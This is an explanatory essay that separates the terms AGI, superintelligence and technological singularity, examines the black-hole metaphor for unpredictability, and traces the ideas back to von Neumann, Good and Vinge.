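# AGI, superintelligence and the technological singularity: how the terms became confused, and what the black-hole metaphor implies

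## What the three terms mean and how they differ

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. A superintelligence (often ASI, for artificial superintelligence) is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field. The technological singularity is a proposed turning point in history, caused by greater-than-human intelligence, after which older ways of forecasting fail. None of the three has an agreed test, and heads of AI companies disagree about whether the terms are useful. Zeteo's glossary for general readers, *AGI, ASI, RSI?* (2026), reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects his company to reach AGI by the end of the year, and that Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, calls AGI a "marketing term".

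The word "general" in AGI refers to breadth, and distinguishes such a system from programs that do one job, however well they do it. Definitions differ on how wide the range of tasks must be and whose performance sets the standard. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions and objected that a familiar one, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Later writers have specified them in different ways. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use the median human's performance on most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. One of the definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal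 of AI research* (2025) requires a system to be better than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, which is close to superintelligence.

The term superintelligence specifies both a level of ability and its breadth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields include social skills and practical wisdom as well as creative work in science. Such an intellect could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. He excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

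There is less agreement on how far a superintelligence must surpass humans. Morris and colleagues require only that it outperform every human across a wide range of tasks. Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. In some domains, such as noughts and crosses, nothing can beat a careful human, so an entry on the forum LessWrong requires a superintelligence to be either far better than all humans or as good as possible in each domain.

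Unlike the other two terms, which describe systems, "singularity" describes an event or a limit on forecasting. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word, which he took from mathematics and physics, where it marks a place at which a description breaks down. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) applies it to the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence, and also calls it "a point where our models must be discarded", which is a limit on what forecasters can do. The event and the failure of forecasting usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. Forecasters might see the event coming and predict its effects tolerably well, and a war or a pandemic can make forecasts collapse when no superhuman mind exists.

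### Breadth and level on one grid

The clearest way to separate breadth from level of performance is the grid that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew up in 2023. Its rows grade a system's performance against that of people. From Level 2 upward, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. The two columns separate narrow systems, built for a clearly scoped task, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. To be placed at a level in the general column, a system must reach that level on most tasks. The grid's examples date from 2023.

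| Level of performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Calculator software | People doing piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging (an unskilled human, or somewhat better) | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent (50th percentile of skilled adults) | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert (90th percentile) | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (99th percentile) | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
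| 5: Superhuman (better than every human) | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None yet; this cell is ASI |

Morris and colleagues put a pocket calculator at Level 0, the lowest, because they do not count it as AI. That placement hides the fact that no person can match a calculator at arithmetic. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), the science journalist George Musser instead calls calculators superhuman but narrow, which better shows that level and breadth vary separately. Chess engines cannot write a letter, yet they reach the highest levels of the narrow column. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, is at Level 4, and the modern engine Stockfish is at Level 5.

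ChatGPT, as it was in September 2023, is the reverse case. Morris and colleagues judged it competent at short essays and simple coding but only "emerging" at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they placed it at Level 1 of the general column. They named that cell "Emerging AGI", which has probably added to the confusion, because a reader can conclude that Google DeepMind certified ChatGPT as AGI. The group wrote that Level 2, "Competent AGI", best fits most earlier ideas of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig did argue in 2023 that the language models of the day were already AGI because they were general. Morris and colleagues replied that generality without reliable performance is not enough.

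A current model such as GPT-6 Astra can fairly be placed in the general column, at Level 1 or Level 2, but the choice between them is open. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026 and, Musser reports, said that AGI may have arrived or be imminent. Genewein and colleagues, who equate AGI with Level 2, describe current models as a class as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, which would put them at Level 1. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who first promoted the term AGI, told Musser that Astra does nothing he could not do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. He meant this as a reservation, but he is not a median adult, and a system that matches him on a wide range of tasks would comfortably clear the Level 2 bar on those tasks.

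It stays open partly because nobody has built the test. Morris and colleagues offered no benchmark and declined to say what share of tasks a system must pass, except that it would be very high. They said that testers should keep adding new tasks, and that showing a system is *not* AGI is easier, since a few ordinary human tasks it cannot do will suffice. A Google DeepMind sequel, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), still finds that existing benchmarks miss part of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to a single number. They adapted the structure of human intelligence tests and scored ten abilities at up to 10% each, with 100% meaning AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks on two of the ten abilities and zero on another, so its overall score is a poor summary of what it can do.

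The 2023 grid's two columns may also be too few. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose graded levels of generality, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their objection that the grid treats breadth as a yes-or-no matter. The objection has grown stronger with time because a yes-or-no column is adequate for a narrow program, but the argument over present models is almost entirely about *how* general they are.

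### The usual chain, and worlds in which it breaks

Popular accounts tend to join the three terms in a sequence. Somebody builds AGI, and the AGI does AI research. This starts recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems produce more capable successors that do the same in turn. The improvement becomes a runaway process, which the statistician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion", and ends in superintelligence, which brings on the singularity. The sequence combines at least three empirical claims, any of which could be false, although it sounds like one idea when told quickly.

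How easily AGI would lead to recursive self-improvement depends on how AGI is defined. A system that matched the median adult at nearly every desk job could answer letters, keep accounts and tutor children, but it might not be able to do frontier AI research, which the median adult cannot do. In that case, a few thousand specialists would still have to design its successor. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AGI would speed up research even if it were no better at it than people, because it could run as many fast copies. That is a good argument if the system can do the research at all, which a median standard does not guarantee. The step is much easier if AGI means something better than the smartest humans. Recursive improvement may also start before AGI. Genewein and colleagues count automated searches for better network designs and AI help with chip design as weak forms of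 it that are arguably already under way.

The next step, from self-improvement to superintelligence, is not guaranteed. AI systems could run the research at every large laboratory, with each generation better than the last at programming and mathematical proof, where a machine can check the answers. Their progress in judgement, negotiation and scientific taste could still level off near the human standard, because nobody knows how to score those things above it. Such systems would be superb at mathematics but fall well short of the "practically every field" that superintelligence requires. Genewein and colleagues treat this lack of scalable feedback as one of the most plausible practical barriers, and note that improvement loops often reach a plateau, as happened with the game-playing program AlphaZero. They also list three routes to superintelligence that do not depend on a self-improvement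 loop: more computing power and data, a new kind of algorithm, and large collectives of AGI systems working together.

A superintelligence could exist without bringing about a singularity. It might design a much better battery in an afternoon, while the mines, factories and planning permissions took fifteen years. Economists might raise their growth forecasts twice and find that the revised forecasts held. Genewein and colleagues point out that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and that physical experiments and manufacturing cannot go arbitrarily fast. Vinge, by contrast, expected greater-than-human intelligence to make progress much more rapid and to produce still more intelligent entities on ever shorter time scales. He may be right, but his prediction is about factories and institutions as well as minds, and no definition of superintelligence includes it.

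A singularity could also happen without AGI. Of the four routes Vinge listed in 1993, one was a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. The others were a large computer network that wakes up together with its users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He called the path through networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification and thought it very likely an easier road than pure AI, since the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. If machines always remained narrow tools, but implants and genetic changes produced people who could out-think every scientist now alive and remade the world faster than anyone else could follow, that would be a singularity in Vinge's full sense. The enhanced people might be superintelligences too, because Bostrom's definition doesn't specify what a superintelligence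 must be made of, and AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* says that a sufficiently augmented human could qualify.

Vinge also described a world in which nothing on the list happens. Engineers fail to automate the design work that increasingly complex hardware needs, performance levels off, and people have very powerful machines that never "wake up". He thought this world would probably look like a golden age, and also like the end of progress.

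### Slippage

The three terms each have several definitions, so a speaker can move from one meaning to another without noticing. Slippage here means using one term where another belongs, or changing a term's criteria without saying so.

The most obvious confusion is using one term in place of another. A minister might, for example, announce a fund to prepare for AGI and then describe machines that out-think every scientist alive, which would be superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean what he would call ASI. People also equate the singularity with superintelligence. Wikipedia's entry *Technological singularity*, as it stood in September 2014, defined the singularity as the theoretical emergence of superintelligence. This makes the last link of the chain, from superintelligence to the singularity, true by definition, so nobody has to argue for it.

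A speaker can also keep the term but lower its threshold. For example, a company that promised a system able to do any office job might declare AGI when its model passes an accountancy exam. The remedy is to set the test in advance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits definitions based on human intelligence tests with this advantage, since psychologists had already set the list of abilities and nobody can narrow it after seeing a system's results without declaring a revision. Thresholds also move upward. Musser recalls that the AI field used to redraw the line between people and machines after each advance, first at chess and then at Go, to keep the two apart.

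The remaining form treats a gradual process as if it were the event, as when a columnist learns that software now writes most of a firm's code and reports that the singularity has happened. Faster change is relevant evidence about the singularity, but it is not a turning point. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* records the view of some writers that the networked present is already beyond anything earlier cultures could have predicted, so some version of the singularity is behind us. By that standard, the printing press would probably qualify too. A forecaster who would rather not name a date can do the opposite and treat the event as a gradual process. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Altman said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. That may well be true of AGI, but it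 also means that nobody can be shown to have missed the milestone.

The table lists what an observer would need to see before accepting that each term applies. The AGI row follows Morris and colleagues' wording, and the superintelligence row follows Bostrom's. Vinge gave no test for the singularity, so its row is a reconstruction from his description.

| Term | What it names | What would have to be observed |
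|---|---|---|
| AGI | Breadth of ability in one system | On a test fixed in advance, the system equals the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, including learning new ones, and testers who keep adding ordinary human tasks rarely find one it fails |
| Superintelligence | Level of ability across that breadth | The system, or the enhanced person, far outperforms the best humans in nearly every field, including science, practical wisdom and social skill; records in a few fields do not count |
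| Technological singularity | An event in history, and a limit on prediction | Greater-than-human intelligence exists and drives events, and from about that date forecasts written down beforehand, by methods that used to work, fail across many fields |

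## Singularities and event horizons in mathematics and physics

"Singularity" and "event horizon" had exact meanings before Vinge borrowed "singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function or an equation stops giving a usable value. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, a gravitational singularity is where the theory's description of spacetime breaks down, as at the centre of a model black hole. An event horizon is a boundary from beyond which no signal can ever reach a given outside observer. A model black hole has both, which is probably why popular writing confuses them. In principle either can exist without the other, and they limit prediction in different ways.

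### Functions that fail at a point

The simplest example of a singularity is 1/x at x = 0. The function equals 10 at 0.1, 1,000 at 0.001 and −1,000 at −0.001. It has no value at zero, because no number multiplied by zero gives 1. Mathematicians call this a pole. It is an orderly kind of singularity, because the function's magnitude grows at a known rate as x approaches zero from either side, and multiplying the function by x removes the singularity. The function can be calculated everywhere except at zero, as easily on one side as on the other.

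The function exp(1/z), which is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power 1/z, behaves much worse near z = 0. If z shrinks to zero through positive numbers, the function grows without limit, reaching about 22,000 at z = 0.1 and about 2.7 × 10⁴³ at z = 0.01. If z approaches zero through negative numbers, the function shrinks towards zero instead. If z approaches zero along the imaginary numbers (multiples of the square root of −1), the function keeps moving round a circle without approaching a limit. The function takes every value except zero infinitely often in any neighbourhood of z = 0, however small. For example, it equals 7 at z = 1/(ln 7 + 2πin) for any whole number n, and these points approach zero as n grows.

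Mathematicians call such a point an essential singularity, and multiplying the function by a power of z never removes it. It is the closest thing in elementary mathematics to unpredictability, since a tiny error in z near zero can change the answer to almost anything. The function still has exactly one value at every other point, however close to zero, so the uncertainty comes from imperfect knowledge of z.

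Some singularities are only defects of notation. The expression sin(x)/x is undefined at x = 0, where it becomes 0/0, but it approaches 1 from both sides, and defining its value there as 1 gives a smooth function. Longitude has a similar defect at the North Pole, where it has no definite value because all the meridians meet, although nothing is unusual about the Earth's surface at that point.

### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

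A finite-time singularity is a date at which a quantity in a growth equation becomes infinite. The standard equation is

dx/dt = x^k

where the left side is the speed at which a quantity x grows, and k sets how strongly that speed depends on the size x has already reached. Everything turns on whether k exceeds 1.

If k = 1, growth is exponential. The quantity doubles every 0.69 units of time forever, but it is finite at every date. The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, makes the same point about the equation Thomas Malthus used for population: its growth is unlimited but has no singularity at any finite time. The exponential curves that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made famous therefore never reach a singularity, however steep they look.

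If k = 2, the solution that starts at 1 is x = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit. For any k above 1, a quantity that starts at 1 becomes infinite at t = 1/(k − 1), which is 2 units for k = 1.5, 10 units for k = 1.1 and 100 units for k = 1.01. This makes forecasting difficult, because someone who measures k as 1.01, give or take 0.02, cannot tell whether the quantity will become infinite at t = 100, sooner, or never.

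### The doomsday formula of 1960

The best-known application to real data is a short article in *Science*. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, examined the growth of the world's population over two thousand years. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Heinz von Foerster, who worked in cybernetics (the study of feedback and control), suspected with his co-authors that people differ, because they communicate and form coalitions against nature. A larger population might then grow faster per head. They wrote that assumption into the growth equation and fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, the latest of them for 1958. The best fit was

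N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. In the growth equation above, this corresponds to k of about 2.01. The margins of error were 5.5 years on the date, 0.14 × 10¹¹ on the numerator and 0.009 on the exponent, and the fit typically missed the estimates by about 7%.

At t = 2026.87 the denominator is zero and the population is infinite. That decimal falls in mid-November, but the margin of error of five and a half years is too wide to identify a day. Yakovenko explains that the choice of 13 November was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. The table compares the formula with World Bank totals from *Population, Total for World*, a page on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

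| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.44 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.16 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.85 |
| 2025 | 96.3 | 8.22 |

For about thirty years the formula predicted population well, and if anything its predictions were too low. The economist Javier Birchenall found that it was more accurate than conventional projections, which repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s; Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) summarises his essay on the 1960 article. In 1987 Umpleby titled a follow-up "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The real population fell behind the formula in about 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), and the World Bank's figures agree to within a year or so.

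The growth rate had fallen below the formula's prediction much earlier, in about 1975 by the World Bank's figures, and has stayed below it every year since. The total remained "ahead of schedule" for almost two more decades only because it was already above the predicted level. Anyone who checked only the total in 1987 would have thought the model sound, although its central assumption, that growth per head rises with population, had already failed.

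So the formula broke down decades before its singular date. The infinity marked only the latest date to which the formula could hold, and did not describe the population itself. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) shows algebraically how such a breakdown can happen. It derives the same curve from a more general growth equation by assuming that a certain quantity stays far below 1. That quantity grows with the population, so as the singular date approaches, the assumption fails and the derivation no longer holds, before the curve reaches infinity.

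The date also depends on which stretch of history one fits. Von Foerster and colleagues thought it fairly stable. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted it to within 30 years from the evidence of his day, and Charlemagne to within 300. Yakovenko, with better data, found that population followed one curve until about 1700 and a much faster one afterwards, a change he attributes to industry and fossil fuels. The earlier curve becomes infinite in the year 3130 and the later one in 2030. A careful statistician in 1650 would therefore have predicted a date eleven centuries later than the new curve gives, and wouldn't have known that the curve was going to change.

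Yakovenko also proposes a correction to the formula. On a plot of 1 divided by the population, the data from 1800 to 2000 lie close to a straight line that falls toward zero, below which the population would be negative. After 2000, the data bend away from the line. He fits the bend with a smooth curve in which the population peaks in 2030 at 8.23 billion. That peak already looks too low, because the World Bank's total for 2025 was 8.22 billion, after a rise of about 75 million in a year. Nautilus cites a United Nations estimate of around 10 billion by 2100. Demographers disagree about the peak, but they can still make forecasts even though the 1960 formula has failed.

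Von Foerster and his colleagues did not expect the population to become infinite either. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, objects that Birchenall takes a tongue-in-cheek paper too literally. The paper's closing pages support his objection. They call for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady, and estimate that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time. According to SciTechDaily, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

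### Two divisions by zero in one black hole

General relativity also has infinities. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published the first exact solution of Einstein's equations, which describes spacetime around a spherical mass M. It contains the factor 1 − 2GM/(c²r), where G is the gravitational constant, c is the speed of light and r is the circumference of a circle around the mass divided by 2π. One term in the solution has this factor in its denominator, so it becomes infinite when the factor is zero, at r = 2GM/c², a length now called the Schwarzschild radius. The factor itself becomes infinite at r = 0, so the solution as written has two singularities.

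The Sun's Schwarzschild radius is about 3 kilometres. The Sun has no horizon because its actual radius is about 696,000 kilometres and the Schwarzschild solution applies only outside the matter. Sagittarius A*, the object at the centre of our galaxy, has a mass of about 4.3 million Suns. Its Schwarzschild radius is about 12.7 million kilometres, roughly a fifth of Mercury's distance from the Sun. Its matter lies inside that radius, so it is a black hole.

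Physicists took decades to see that the singularity at the Schwarzschild radius differs from the one at r = 0. Lewis and Kwan (2007), in *No Way Back*, recount that the trouble at the Schwarzschild radius led Einstein to argue in 1939 that black holes could not form. Arthur Eddington had already written down coordinates that run smoothly through this radius in 1924, apparently without realising their significance, and David Finkelstein rediscovered them in 1958. In these coordinates the Schwarzschild radius is an ordinary part of spacetime that things can cross inwards but not outwards. The infinity there came from the earlier choice of coordinates, much as longitude fails at the Pole. The singularity at r = 0, however, appears in every coordinate system, as Urbański (2024) notes in *Prolonging The Inevitable*.

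Curvature gives a test that doesn't depend on coordinates. A standard measure, the Kretschmann scalar, equals 48G²M²/(c⁴r⁶) around a black hole that does not rotate. It is finite at the horizon, where it is smaller for larger black holes, and infinite at r = 0. A person falling in would feel curvature as a tide, a difference between the pull on their head and feet. At the horizon of Sagittarius A*, the difference over two metres is about a ten-thousandth of the gravity at the Earth's surface. At the horizon of a black hole with the mass of the Sun, it would be about two billion times the Earth's surface gravity, and tides would kill the person long before they reached the horizon.

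### The person who falls and the person who watches

Someone who fell into Sagittarius A* could not detect the moment of crossing the horizon by any local measurement, and light from the stars outside would continue to reach them. Crossing would, however, change the range of their possible futures. Inside the horizon, the radial coordinate r behaves like a time, so moving to smaller r is as unavoidable as moving towards tomorrow. The singularity is therefore more like a future moment for everyone inside the hole than an object in the middle of it.

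Physicists can predict how long someone who crosses the horizon has before reaching the singularity. The maximum is πGM/c³, or about 66 seconds for Sagittarius A*. Someone who fell freely from far away would have about 28 seconds. Lewis and Kwan showed that a pilot who fell in from outside can gain time by firing a rocket for the right interval and then coasting, contrary to a claim on several websites that struggling only brings death sooner. Urbański found the same mistake in a respected textbook, and adds that no one who starts outside the horizon can quite reach the maximum. These results hold for a black hole that doesn't rotate. Real black holes do, and theorists are less sure of their interiors. Still, physicists can calculate the best way to fire a rocket inside an event horizon, which is good evidence that a horizon doesn't stop prediction.

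A distant observer, however, never sees the traveller cross the horizon. As the traveller approaches it, their light takes longer and longer to escape, so the image slows down, reddens and dims. For Sagittarius A*, the light's wavelength would eventually stretch by a factor of 2.7 about every 85 seconds, so within an hour or so no telescope could detect the image. Lewis and Kwan describe how this delay once misled physicists into thinking that the whole history of the universe would pass before anything fell in. The delay is infinite only in the outside coordinates, and by the traveller's own watch the crossing happens after a finite time.

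### How physics contains the breakdown

The term "event horizon" comes from cosmology, not from the study of black holes. Wolfgang Rindler introduced it in 1956 in the paper *Visual Horizons in World Models*. In some models of an expanding universe, including the one astronomers now favour, light that leaves a sufficiently remote galaxy today will never reach us, because the space in between expands too fast. The boundary now lies some 16 or 17 billion light years away. Nothing unusual happens there, and there is no singularity behind it. Any astronomers on the far side would live under the same physical laws and have a horizon of their own, with us beyond it.

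In *Gravitational Collapse and Space-Time Singularities* (1965), Roger Penrose showed that the singularity in a black hole does not depend on the perfect symmetry of Schwarzschild's solution. Until then, physicists could hope that in a real, lopsided collapse the matter would miss the centre and fly out again. Once enough matter has collapsed into a small region, a closed surface forms from which even light aimed outwards is forced to converge. Penrose proved that, given such a surface and some general conditions (one of them that energy is never negative), at least one path of light must end after a finite stretch, with no continuation.

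The theorem proves less than its reputation suggests. It does not establish what happens where the path ends, or even that curvature becomes infinite there. The University of Texas at Austin's *Black Holes, Worm Holes, and Beyond* describes singularities as the place where present ideas of space and time, and all of physics, break down. Most physicists would agree, and would attribute the breakdown to a flaw in general relativity. They expect a quantum theory of gravity to explain what happens there, much as demographers replaced the formula of 1960, but nobody has completed such a theory.

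If the laws of physics fail at a singularity, anything might in principle come out of it, which would make prediction elsewhere less reliable too. In 1969 Penrose conjectured that this doesn't happen, because every singularity formed by a realistic collapse lies behind an event horizon. No one has proved this conjecture, now called (weak) cosmic censorship. Demetrios Christodoulou found idealised collapses that produce a "naked" singularity, visible from outside, but then showed that even a tiny change in the starting conditions puts it behind a horizon. If the conjecture is right, the horizon protects prediction for anyone outside a black hole, because it keeps the singularity from affecting anything they can see. This is the opposite of the popular image, in which the horizon is what makes prediction impossible.

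The exterior of a black hole is unusually simple, so outside observers can predict a good deal about it even though the interior is hidden. According to the no-hair theorem, which several physicists proved in stages from 1967, three numbers completely describe an isolated black hole that has settled down: its mass, its rotation and its electric charge. Two holes made from different materials would look identical from outside if these three numbers matched. Physicists can use the numbers to calculate how stars orbit the hole, how it bends light and how large a shadow it casts. Astronomers have followed one star through a full 16-year orbit of Sagittarius A*, and its path agrees with general relativity.

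Stephen Hawking's *Breakdown of Predictability in Gravitational Collapse* (1976) makes the strongest argument that black holes limit prediction. Hawking had shown two years earlier that quantum theory makes black holes radiate and so slowly evaporate. The paper argues that this radiation is random except that it depends on the hole's mass, charge and angular momentum. Once the hole has evaporated, information about what fell in would be destroyed, not just hidden behind a horizon, and even a complete description of the universe beforehand would not determine its state afterwards. But Hawking could still give exact statistics for the radiation, including its temperature and the odds of each kind of particle being emitted. He changed his mind about the loss of information in 2004, and most theorists now expect the information to get out, though they still dispute how.

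### What the metaphor can carry

Someone who compares a future with superhuman minds to a black hole could mean any of three things: that no signal gets out, that the laws fail, or that there is no way back. These three features occur close together in a black hole, so it is easy to argue for one and conclude another.

No signal from inside an event horizon can reach an observer outside it. Applied to history, this means that people living before the singularity cannot receive reports from after it, but the same is true of any future date. Forecasters rely instead on regularities that they expect to continue. Astronomers predict eclipses this way, and Lewis and Kwan calculated in the same way how long a fall inside the horizon would last, although no outsider could watch it. The lack of signals therefore does not support the unknowability claim, which is that people cannot predict or understand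 what much smarter minds will do.

The claim that would support unknowability is "the laws fail", which is about the singularity and is the closest to Vinge's own phrase about models that must be discarded. Whether it does depends on which models fail. At the centre of a black hole, the best available theory of gravity fails, and no replacement is ready. The population curve that reaches infinity in November 2026 has three fitted constants, and its failure leaves biology, arithmetic and the rest of demography intact. Extending a trend in computing power or economic output to infinity is much more like the population case. The infinity shows that the trend must break, but not what will replace it or that the replacement is unknowable.

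The claim about crossing is that there is no way back. A society might pass such a point without noticing, as the traveller does at Sagittarius A*, and that possibility is a serious reason for care beforehand. Irreversibility does not determine whether anyone can foresee the result. For example, a town that dams its river may never get the valley back, but its engineers can map the lake's shoreline before they build the dam.

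## Vinge's essays of 1983 and 1993 and their sources

In his 1993 essay, Vinge named two forerunners. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had reported a conversation with John von Neumann, a pioneer of game theory and computing, about a "singularity" in human history, but his report did not mention superhuman minds. I. J. Good had described superhuman machines that design better machines, without using the word "singularity". Vinge had probably been using the term for years before he connected it with either of them. He recalled in a 2001 interview with *Locus*, a science-fiction magazine, that he looked for precursors when NASA asked him for the talk that became the essay.

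### One sentence about von Neumann

Von Neumann died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, a tribute of almost fifty pages, Ulam (1958) gave one sentence to their conversation. He wrote that it centred on the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs in their familiar form could not continue.

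Vinge took the word to be von Neumann's own, but the evidence does not establish this. Ulam's sentence summarizes a conversation without dating it, and does not make clear which of the two men used the word. Ulam also wrote the tribute quickly, and in a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer he described the first draft as hasty and uncorrected (Ulam, 1957). It would therefore be unwise to infer much from the word "essential". Both men knew its mathematical sense, the kind of singularity found in exp(1/z), and if they meant it literally, it was an apt image of unpredictability. But "essential" could equally have meant "fundamental".

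Just before the remark in his tribute, Ulam recalls von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science and that quite different things might occupy people's minds. This suggests that their conversation was about how people live and what they care about. Nothing nearby in the tribute connects the remark with intelligent machines, although von Neumann was working on a theory of automata in his last years.

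On the next page, Ulam describes how von Neumann made forecasts. Von Neumann's detailed knowledge of ancient history shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation", a technique that extends a function from a region where it is known into one where it isn't. Ulam writes that most of von Neumann's guesses about the politics before the Second World War and the fighting during it were amazingly correct. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but it did not come, which shows that even a very good forecaster's method can stop working when no superhuman mind is involved.

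Vinge saw that Ulam's report was about ordinary progress. For him "the superhumanity is the essence", and without it people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He was less careful in the *Locus* interview, where he credited von Neumann with the idea that progress would make the situation unknowable. Ulam wrote only that human affairs could not continue as before, and people can know that their present way of life will end while also knowing what will replace it.

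### Good's argument

Good published the idea of the explosion at least three times. The earliest version is in a report, Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, where he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. The version that Vinge and most later writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It takes up only a few sentences of a long paper, most of which concerns how the brain might store meaning and how a machine might do the same. Set out in steps, the argument is:

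1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defines as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Each of those could in turn design something better.
5. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

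The first premise already assumes a superintelligence in the modern sense, a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything, so the argument shows at most how one superintelligence could lead to greater ones. It does not show that AGI would lead to superintelligence, although people often cite it for that. Good's earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), starts with a less capable machine. He thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably reach that of a human baby at many times the expense, and that of the baby Newton for a little more. They would educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. This version covers the step from human ability to something greater, but it rests on a guess about costs.

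The third step is reasonable. People designed the first machine, and it is a far better designer than they are, so it should be able to improve on their work unless they happened to build the best machine possible. The same reasoning applies to each successor. But it establishes only that each machine can be better than the last, not by how much or how soon.

The explosion therefore also requires that no improvement make the next one harder, a premise Good left out. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine takes a year to design its successor. If every later machine needs half as long as the one before, the entire infinite series takes two years. If every later machine needs twice as long, because the easy improvements come first, ten generations take 1,023 years. If instead the improvements shrink, so that the first successor is 10% better than its designer, the next 5%, the next 2.5%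 and so on, no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Good's stated premises hold in all three cases, but only the first is an explosion.

The premise could be a little weaker, because better designers can cope with harder problems. The outcome depends on whether difficulty rises faster than ability. If the two rise together, each generation takes about as long as the last and brings about the same proportional gain, so growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. Good might still have called that an explosion, because in a note to the 1962 essay he defined "explosive" as far faster than had ever occurred before in any science, which doesn't require infinite growth.

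In his 1962 essay, Good considered the possibility that machine intelligence has a ceiling. Computers would then be extremely useful for information retrieval but would write uninspired music and poetry. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed, but he gave no reason. In a note he mentioned that a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise, just as firms and countries can be too large, though he preferred other explanations of why people are not cleverer. An editor of the book added a warning that some scientific problems, such as those in psychical research, might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. This warning concerns the premise that Good left unstated. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later treated Good's paragraph as a question about growth when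 a mind uses its improved abilities to improve itself further, and he classed the subject as an open problem.

Good's dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. His argument is conditional on somebody building the first machine, so the wrong dates do not refute it.

Vinge objected that Good had described the runaway but not pursued its most disturbing consequences, since such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. This is a little unfair, because Good called the machine the last invention people need make only if it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, and he remarked that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point. In 1959 he had written that the outcome could be Utopia or the extermination of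 the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

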